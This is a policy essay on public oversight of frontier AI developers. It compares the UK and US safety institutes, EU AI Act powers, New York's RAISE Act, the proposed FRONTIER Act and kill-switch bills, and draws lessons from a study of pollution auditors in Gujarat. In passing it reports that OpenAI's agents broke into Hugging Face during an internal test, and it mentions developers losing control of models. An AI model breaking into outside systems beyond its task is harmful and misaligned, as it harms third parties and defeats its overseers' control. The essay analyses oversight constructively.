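Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. That November, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. The institute would still have had a sponsoring department, as the OBR does, but if the bill had defined its job, a minister could no longer have changed that job by letter. The bill had still not appeared by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

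On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill. The committee points out that developers deal voluntarily with AISI, which has no statutory power, and that no regulator can test an AI system before release or prevent its release (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). It wants a single independent oversight body, established by law, which could set codes of practice and transparency requirements and impose sanctions (IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, complained that ministers lacked urgency and argued that, in a sector moving this fast, a government that waits to see what happens will notice growing risks too late (TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*).

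The committee proposes a single body that could test AI systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*. They are lawyers who advise businesses, and they worry that one regulator for every sector would lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and legal services. The new body would also be reluctant to revise its own decisions, as regulators usually are.

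The government was due to reply to the committee by 14 November. On 17 November, Ludlam and colleagues wrote that the reply was still expected and that the recommendations had no legal force. Sobel had also introduced his own bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which he defined by its ability to seriously damage the UK's security. According to Mondaq, the bill was unlikely to progress far without government support.

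Ministers have made smaller promises. In his October speech Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He announced amendments to a cyber security bill already before Parliament on how organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even the duty to report incidents might apply only to victims, such as the operators of essential services, not AI companies (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

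Polo's criticism is fair, but a statute would solve only part of AISI's problem. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but it could not make an American company hand over a model that the American government had told it to keep in the US, and the company might launch later in Britain. A statute would do more to stop ministers from redirecting AISI, because that depends only on Parliament.

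### American reviews with a secret threshold

The Biden administration set up a US AI Safety Institute soon after the British one. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking.

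Like AISI, CAISI answers to a minister who has views about the industry. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found them behind American models in performance and security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the result to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The finding may well be right, but it suited his department. Such findings would be easier to trust if CAISI regularly reported on American models in the same detail.

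Executive Order 14409 created a separate, classified assessment of what models can do in cyber-attacks. Under the process described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a small group of national security officials builds a secret set of tests and chooses a threshold. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the model is first released to "trusted partners", which are companies that get it early and can include operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary.

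The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so CAISI does not make the most important judgement in the process. The Federation objects that no outside technical experts can catch the NSA's mistakes. It also points out that the order does not publicly define a covered model, and that without published criteria nobody can assess whether a company deserves to be a trusted partner.

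Some of this should stay secret, because a detailed test of whether a model can break into a power station would help people who want to break into one. But that risk does not explain why only the agency that writes the test should mark it, and publishing the rules for choosing trusted partners would not reveal how to attack anything.

The Federation proposes sending the evaluation standards to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for an outside check. The centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government, since they work for agencies such as the Defense Department. They could catch technical errors but would find it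 harder to tell the public that a review had been political.

The word "voluntary" may also understate the government's influence. Business Standard reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the administration's current approach with a licensing system in which developers need approval before release. It also reports that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

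If they are right, American officials can influence a release without publishing a standard, a result or a reason. A model might be delayed because it failed a hacking test, because officials needed more time or because the company had annoyed an official, and outsiders would see only the delay. Several bills in Congress would replace this arrangement with powers written into law.

### What the European Commission can demand

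The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, and has extra rules for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, although the developer can argue otherwise. Developers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

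The AI Office, part of the European Commission, does most of the EU's examination of frontier AI. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for its technical documentation, its test results and anything else needed to check compliance. A request has to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before a request is sent, the AI Office can hold a structured discussion with the developer.

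Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million for refusing access. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

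These powers are much stronger than AISI's or CAISI's, but they have limits. The Act mainly concerns models that developers place on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research can fall outside it. That is a serious gap for claims about how much AI speeds up a developer's research. A developer can also delay a European launch to avoid scrutiny. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 92 does not require it to publish what an evaluation finds.

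A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. The Commission chooses its members, who must be independent of AI developers, declare their interests and take no instructions from anyone. The panel has two unusual powers. If it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" with its reasons. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if the panel needs it for its work.

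Like the OBR, the panel can raise a problem that nobody in government has asked about. But it has to persuade the Commission to send a request, and the Commission can decide not to act on an alert.

### New York's centre and the RAISE Act

On 10 November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which she presented as a way to check companies' work rather than trust their claims. The centre is at Binghamton University, part of the state university system, and brings together about 80 experts from across the state. ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) reports that its interim directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who runs research at Columbia University. The centre will use the computers of Empire AI, a consortium with about $340 million of public money and $160 million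 from private investors.

Academics have more freedom than civil servants to publish results that embarrass a governor, but the centre's weakness is its limited access. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its researchers can test publicly available models, which can be valuable because skilled outsiders often find faults a developer missed. They can't see a model before release or read the internal records behind a claim.

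The RAISE Act will require large developers to disclose more. Starting on 1 January 2027, they must register with the state, publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. According to *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, from Governor Kathy Hochul's office, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company could take three weeks to decide whether an agent's behaviour counted as an incident and still report on time.

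The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will assess large developers and issue annual reports. If a developer fails to file a required report or makes a false statement, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes, so embarrassment and legal costs may deter it more than the penalty.

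Even with the new law, New York's centre has scientists and computers but no special access to developers, while the oversight office will receive developers' reports but has no testing programme of its own. A researcher at Binghamton who suspects that a published safety framework leaves something out can test the public model and write to the oversight office, but neither the researcher nor the office can order the developer to hand over the unreleased model.

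### Independence from ministers and power over data

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, is the clearest example of an independent body without inside access to developers. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research in an annual report and do not test models, so they cannot cover important results that developers keep private.

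The bodies that do test models are less independent of politicians. Governments have renamed AISI and CAISI and changed their priorities without new legislation. The AI Office has a firm basis in law, but it answers to the Commission, which also wants a successful European AI industry. A chancellor cannot dismiss the OBR's leaders without MPs' consent, but none of these bodies has a similar safeguard.

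Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research "not yet by a factor of 2", but the private version of its risk report expressed much less certainty about this. The difference makes the statement a useful test of these arrangements. AISI or CAISI could have asked for the private version, but Anthropic could have refused. New York's centre could have studied only the public wording. The state's attorney general can sue over false statements, but that power would not have applied here because the statement was not false.

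The Commission would have had a better chance. If it could show that the information was relevant to a model on the EU market, it could demand the private version, and Anthropic would risk a large fine for a misleading answer even if every sentence in it was true. But that rule covers only what a company tells the Commission. Anthropic could give the Commission a full answer and leave its public report unchanged, and readers would learn about the difference only if the Commission published it.

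## Institutional forms proposed for a frontier AI body

A public body could tell the public how the private version of Anthropic's risk report differed from the published one only if it had the right to read the private version and to publish its findings. Politicians and companies rarely included both rights in their 2026 proposals. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July.

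A frontier AI body could take six broad forms. Where the general form leaves a point open, the table describes the example.

| Form and example | Who directs it | Who pays | Data it can compel | What it must publish | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory analytic body, such as the OBR | Experts whom ministers cannot easily dismiss | Government | Government information only | Its forecasts and reports | No |
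| Office of the legislature, such as the former US Office of Technology Assessment | A board of legislators from both parties | The legislature | Documents and witnesses, if the board votes for a subpoena | Reports to committees | No |
| Regulator that can block release, such as the commerce secretary under the FRONTIER Act | A member of the government | Mainly government | Verifiers' full reports and supporting material | Final orders, with redactions | Yes |
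| State-licensed private verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act | Their own managers, under a licence | The developers they check | Records, staff and systems of the largest developers | Nothing themselves; developers publish redacted copies | No |
| Industry-funded body under public supervision, such as the one Demis Hassabis proposed | A board, perhaps with a majority from outside the industry | Developers | Models before release, once submission is compulsory | Undecided | Yes, once submission is compulsory |
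| Expert panel, such as the one behind the *International AI Safety Report* | Scientists | Governments | Nothing | A periodic report | No |

The first form has a long record in public finance, but there seems to be no published proposal for an AI equivalent of the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility or the US Congressional Budget Office. Such a body would be public and permanent, and its main job would be to publish judgements on developers' claims. The British committee that called for an AI bill wants a regulator. Most American proposals would have private firms do the checking and officials make the decisions. Even the "Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office" proposed in an earlier bill in the US Congress would have overseen frontier models, certain chips and cloud computing.

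An expert panel is the easiest form to create, because it needs no power over anyone. If two published studies disagree about whether a model helps people make a pathogen, a panel can explain that one tested beginners and the other tested biology graduates. Like the UN panel, though, it could not use results that developers keep private.

### The technology office that Congress closed

Congress used to have an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), created in 1972 to give members independent advice on subjects such as energy, medicine and weapons. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties. The OTA published about 750 reports, which usually set out several policy options without recommending one.

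The board could subpoena documents and witnesses by majority vote. Each party held six of the twelve seats, so a majority needed at least one vote from each side. A similar rule might suit an AI office, because a developer could not easily dismiss a bipartisan demand for its records as a political attack. The rule would also let either party protect a company it favoured by voting together against a subpoena.

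In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress, which had promised to cut Congress's own spending, stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Critics complained that its reports took too long, and some conservatives resented its sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence plans. Congress never repealed the act that created the OTA, so the office still exists in law, though it has had no staff for three decades.

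The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) survived the Congress that defunded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). One likely reason is that committees needed the CBO's cost estimates to move their bills forward, whereas they could legislate without reading an OTA report. An AI office would be safer from abolition if legislators regularly needed its work. For example, the law could require an assessment from the office before Congress voted to renew or loosen the rules on developers.

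The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over some of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment and has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019. Under the FRONTIER Act, the GAO would report every year on the private firms that check developers, including whether those firms were independent of the AI industry. Because the GAO answers to Congress, it could criticise a licensing system run by the Commerce Department. The bill does not require it to examine the developers' own claims.

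### What the FRONTIER Act would let verifiers see

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's duties grow with its size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations has to report serious incidents and publish basic information about each new model. The strictest rules apply to developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, estimates that roughly five developers meet these thresholds.

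Each of those companies would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department, and give it unredacted documents and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not withhold unfavourable findings from the department.

The bill applies to models that a company uses only internally, which European law does not always cover. It also requires a verifier to report within seven days if new information undermines its earlier finding that a developer's safeguards were adequate.

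However, verifiers have to answer an extremely hard question. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh the expected losses from catastrophe. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion, and the catastrophe that worries the verifier would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes; at 3 per cent, the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities well enough to tell 1 per cent from 3 per cent, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. The test also sets no upper limit on risk, so a developer could justify a greater danger by predicting greater benefits.

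The public would see less than the verifier. Within 30 days of receiving a report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact material where reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security and a few other interests, but must explain what kind of material it removed and why. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can ask the department to review a redaction they consider too broad. Researchers and journalists cannot, and the bill exempts the reports held by the department from freedom of information requests.

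The department must revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier approved proves to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. To protect its licence, a cautious verifier might therefore list every weakness it could think of, and a long list can obscure the most important one. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe by requiring victims to prove wilful misconduct. That protection may be necessary to attract any verifiers, since one disaster could bankrupt a small firm, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless work.

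The bill goes further than New York's law against false statements. A developer may not knowingly "convey a false impression" about the subjects it must cover in the report published with a new model. Anthropic's published claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" might still have been allowed, because the bill exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and would have large developers report the risks from using their own models separately and confidentially, normally every three months. A verifier could have read both versions of Anthropic's report, but the public would have learned about the difference from a document that Anthropic had redacted.

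The system would be slow to start. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the department would have until late August to write the licensing rules. If it then licensed the first verifier in December 2027, the largest developers would have until December 2028 to hire one.

### What the states have enacted

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies powers to check it. The paper concludes that the state still has to strengthen this checking.

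With SB 315, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). California then enacted SB 813 and AB 1405. Their sponsors had amended the bills in June 2026 to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). A version of SB 813 that CalMatters published, dating from before the governor signed it, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for selecting and regulating independent verification organisations, which must have proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

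A compliance audit, like the one in Illinois, checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan, not whether its model is safe enough. If the plan promises two days of testing for biological risks, an auditor can confirm that the testing took two days without judging whether two days was long enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the largest developers would also be assessed on whether their models are safe enough. Other companies with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would need only the compliance audit.

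The reporter Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois before they passed. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has called this strategy "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws create a national standard before Congress does. Rules that companies helped write are more likely to pass and easier to follow, but companies have little reason to suggest the checks they would find most uncomfortable.

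The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress passed the bill in 2027, the Illinois audits might never begin.

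### Who could order a stop

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a regulator modelled on the one for aviation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new airliner design before the aircraft can carry passengers, and can ground the aircraft later. But a regulator with these powers may still have to rely on the manufacturer's evidence. The agency lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work, an arrangement that official inquiries criticised after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

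The draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress gives the government much less power than an aviation regulator has. Under the bill, as summarised in the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer. The government could block a model only if it threatened to cause a disaster in the near future that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The disaster would have to result from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the developer's loss of control over its model. The department would also have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

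Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the latest facts. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

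The 90-day limit makes sense because a developer may be able to fix a dangerous fault in a few weeks. The rules on publication are weaker. The secretary must publish final orders, with any redactions, but provisional orders go only to the developer and committees of Congress, so customers could lose access to a model for six weeks without any official explanation.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer rely on informal requests like those reporters described in 2026, unless they gave a different reason.

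The American AI Security Act would require a review before release. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, extendable by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but a shortage of testers could let a dangerous model through. Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's two sponsors, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

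The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Based on the details in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill might not cover a similar attack. It excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others, but the attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

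### An industry body under public supervision

Hassabis modelled his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. The White House was considering a similar plan for AI in July 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Council on Foreign Relations.

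An industry-funded body could pay higher salaries than a government department, which would help it recruit people who can test frontier models properly. The Council considers these people the scarcest resource. But companies would be paying for judgements on their own products. The Council compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of investments paid the agencies that rated them. To limit this conflict, FINRA gives public representatives more board seats than the industry. Some critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public representatives gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

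An AI body modelled on FINRA would face two problems that FINRA does not. Its early access to every developer's models would make it a prime target for spies, and its findings could be military secrets. Allied governments would also hesitate to accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards.

The Council would divide the work into three separately funded parts. Funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", companies could pay for shared testing tools, and the third part would be evaluation. This division is sensible, but testing tools are not always neutral. GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, largely because the harness changed. Whoever pays for the tools could therefore influence the results without changing the standard.

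The American industry currently operates under a voluntary accord that six technology company chiefs signed in September with President Trump, who has called for "self-policing". The accord relies mainly on measures such as internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). This arrangement resembles FINRA without oversight by the Securities and Exchange Commission, because no public supervisor can make a company change its auditor or publish an unfavourable report.

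### Where the federal proposals stand

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce secretary | In House committees since 23 July |
| Trahan's revision of it | Not yet clear; officials could order developers to correct inadequate safeguards | Outline of 19 November, without a bill text |
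| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft, not introduced |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, by making recommendations that developers must carry out first | Introduced on 10 November; in House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Department of Homeland Security | In a House committee since July |
| National AI Charter Act | Federal inspectors | Framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal |

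The *FRONTIER Act* has six sponsors, three from each party (LegiScan, 2026). Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November. Trahan has since begun to rework the bill and may go ahead without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would override only weaker state laws and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new models. Those requirements would apply to claims like Anthropic's 26 per cent and "factor of 2" figures, which the original bill covers only indirectly.

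Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. If every member voted and all Democrats voted to override, they would need 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

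### What survives of the fiscal model

A fiscal watchdog checks one government. Official statisticians measure that government's revenue, spending and debt under established accounting rules and usually publish the results within months of the year's end. An AI body would face several multinational companies, no agreed measure of what their models can do, and harms that may be catastrophic but have not happened yet.

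The most serious difference is probably the lack of an agreed measure. The Office for National Statistics, not the OBR, decides what counts as public borrowing, but no similar authority decides when AI "leads" a piece of research. Building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want remains "notoriously difficult", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations adds that a certificate issued at one point in time does not work for a system that keeps changing.

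A new AI body would therefore have to help create the measures it used. Companies would object, with some justification, that it was both setting the measures and judging companies by them. A separate standards organisation could take over the definitions once they were stable. Until then, the body could report results under two or three reasonable definitions, as METR did when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

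Dealing with several companies creates other difficulties. A developer can launch its model in another country first, and it may fear that the body will leak its secrets to a competitor. But an AI body could compare developers with one another, while the OBR has only one Treasury to examine. Suppose five developers each claim that AI has doubled the speed of their research. If four can produce records of projects that finished in half the usual time, the fifth will have to explain why it has none.

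Governments also have a financial reason to accept scrutiny, since lenders charge higher interest when they distrust the public accounts. It is less clear that investors or customers would punish a developer for avoiding scrutiny. A company preparing to sell shares may want an independent body to confirm its claims about a model's capabilities but not to examine its claims about the model's risks.

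Catastrophes are too rare for the body to build a forecasting record on them, but it could build one on capabilities faster than the OBR did on the economy. Suppose it made five forecasts about each of 20 new models a year, for example on whether outsiders would get past a model's safeguards within a month. It would have 100 results soon after the end of the year, whereas the OBR waits years to check its five-year forecasts. The 100 results would provide less evidence than 100 independent tests, because one new technique can improve every company's models at once.

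Among the rules for fiscal watchdogs, those that protect independence apply best to a frontier AI body. A legislature could give the body complete discretion over its methods, set fixed terms for its leaders and let a committee veto their dismissal, much as Parliament did for the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The legislature could also require the body to publish its assumptions and review its own errors every year. None of these rules depends on standard accounts or on examining only one organisation.

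The OBR's single central forecast would not suit an AI body, because no one number sums up whether a model is safe. The OBR's right to information covers only the government, so an AI body would need a right to developers' records, with penalties for refusal. The FRONTIER Act, for example, gives verifiers access to "all other information reasonably necessary" for their work and fines the largest developers up to $1 million a day for refusing. Congress could give the same right to a public body that published its own findings.

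### Whether one body should both analyse and enforce

A single body would make better use of the few people who can test frontier models well, because two bodies would compete to hire them. It could also act faster. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has up to 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, whose staff would then have to understand the verifier's evidence. Developers also tend to answer questions promptly when the body asking can delay their next product.

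The power to stop a release could make companies less candid. In the private version of its risk report, Anthropic admitted that it might already have passed the factor of 2. It might have worded this more carefully, or left it out, if METR had been able to stop a release. A legal right to internal records would reduce this problem, since employees write many of those records for one another and not for a regulator. But a company that expects an inspection can teach its staff to write less down.

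Decisions worth billions of dollars also attract political pressure, which can spread to the analysis behind them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have the final say on emergency orders, even though the secretary's department promotes American business. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could ignore the advice. The secretary would also appoint the under secretary, and the bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal.

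The bill requires written reasons when the secretary stops a model, but not when the secretary decides against stopping one. If a verifier warned of an imminent catastrophe and the secretary did nothing, the public might learn of the warning only from a redacted report weeks later. An independent analytic body could publish its own assessment in the meantime.

American aviation already separates investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, can subpoena evidence and publishes its findings, but it cannot ground an aircraft. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in the 1970s because investigators sometimes have to criticise the regulator. When the board recommends a change, the department has 90 days to reply and must give reasons if it refuses.

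If Congress modelled AI oversight on aviation, as Amodei suggests, it could create an analytic body alongside the regulator. This body would publish its assessment of a model, and the regulator would have to act on it or explain publicly why it had not. Aviation's 90-day deadline for a response would be far too long for a model due out next month, so the law might give the regulator a week.

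## Who pays, who appoints and who does the work

Separating analysis from enforcement does little for a body's independence if the companies it examines can choose the examiners or cut off their funding. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories in western India that changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

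### Auditors who worked for the factories

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the pollution regulator. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the plant's waste water and boiler fumes, and files a report. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The High Court of Gujarat, which created the scheme, added safeguards against this conflict of interest. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

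The safeguards did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements. Auditors known for leniency could expect more clients, and those who agreed the result in advance could save the cost of laboratory work.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000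 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The table compares the engineers' readings with the auditors', using the paper's statistical estimates for eight pollutants.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
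| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, 44 per cent of readings actually exceeded the limit, and auditors hid about two-thirds of those breaches. They hid about one in seven breaches under the new system.

The false readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that auditors invented them. Someone making up a number would want it to pass without looking suspiciously good. For soot and dust from boilers, 73 per cent of auditors' readings under the old system were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings were in that range, and 59 per cent were over the limit.

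Changing the audit firms' incentives was enough to make them more honest. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported fewer passes at the plants where they had been assigned at random, so the result was not due to better auditors choosing to join the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for a small breach, but it did so in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system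 account for part of the estimate. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings lowered it to 0.11 standard deviations.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, because reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when the bonus began. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee without repeat visits lets an auditor do nothing and keep the extra money, and random assignment achieves little if the fee does not pay for the laboratory tests.

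Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors, and that it may not apply to other industries. Repeat tests are also harder to compare in AI than in pollution. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, so a second team could return about ten days later and expect a similar reading. A second team testing a frontier model might find a newer version, or get a different score because it used a different test harness, even if both teams were honest. Repeat tests would need a saved copy of the model and the first team's exact settings.

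The market for frontier AI evaluation is also much smaller than Gujarat's audit market, which had hundreds of plants and, in the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms. The FRONTIER Act's strictest rules would cover roughly five developers, so an evaluator that upset one of them could lose a fifth of its possible customers. Evaluators in a small market have more reputation to protect, which helps, but Duflo and colleagues point out that recent American history gives little reason to rely on reputation alone. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recall in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that before the 2008 crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

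### Who pays AI evaluators now

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, which it justified by the work's importance and urgency, but it said the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term.

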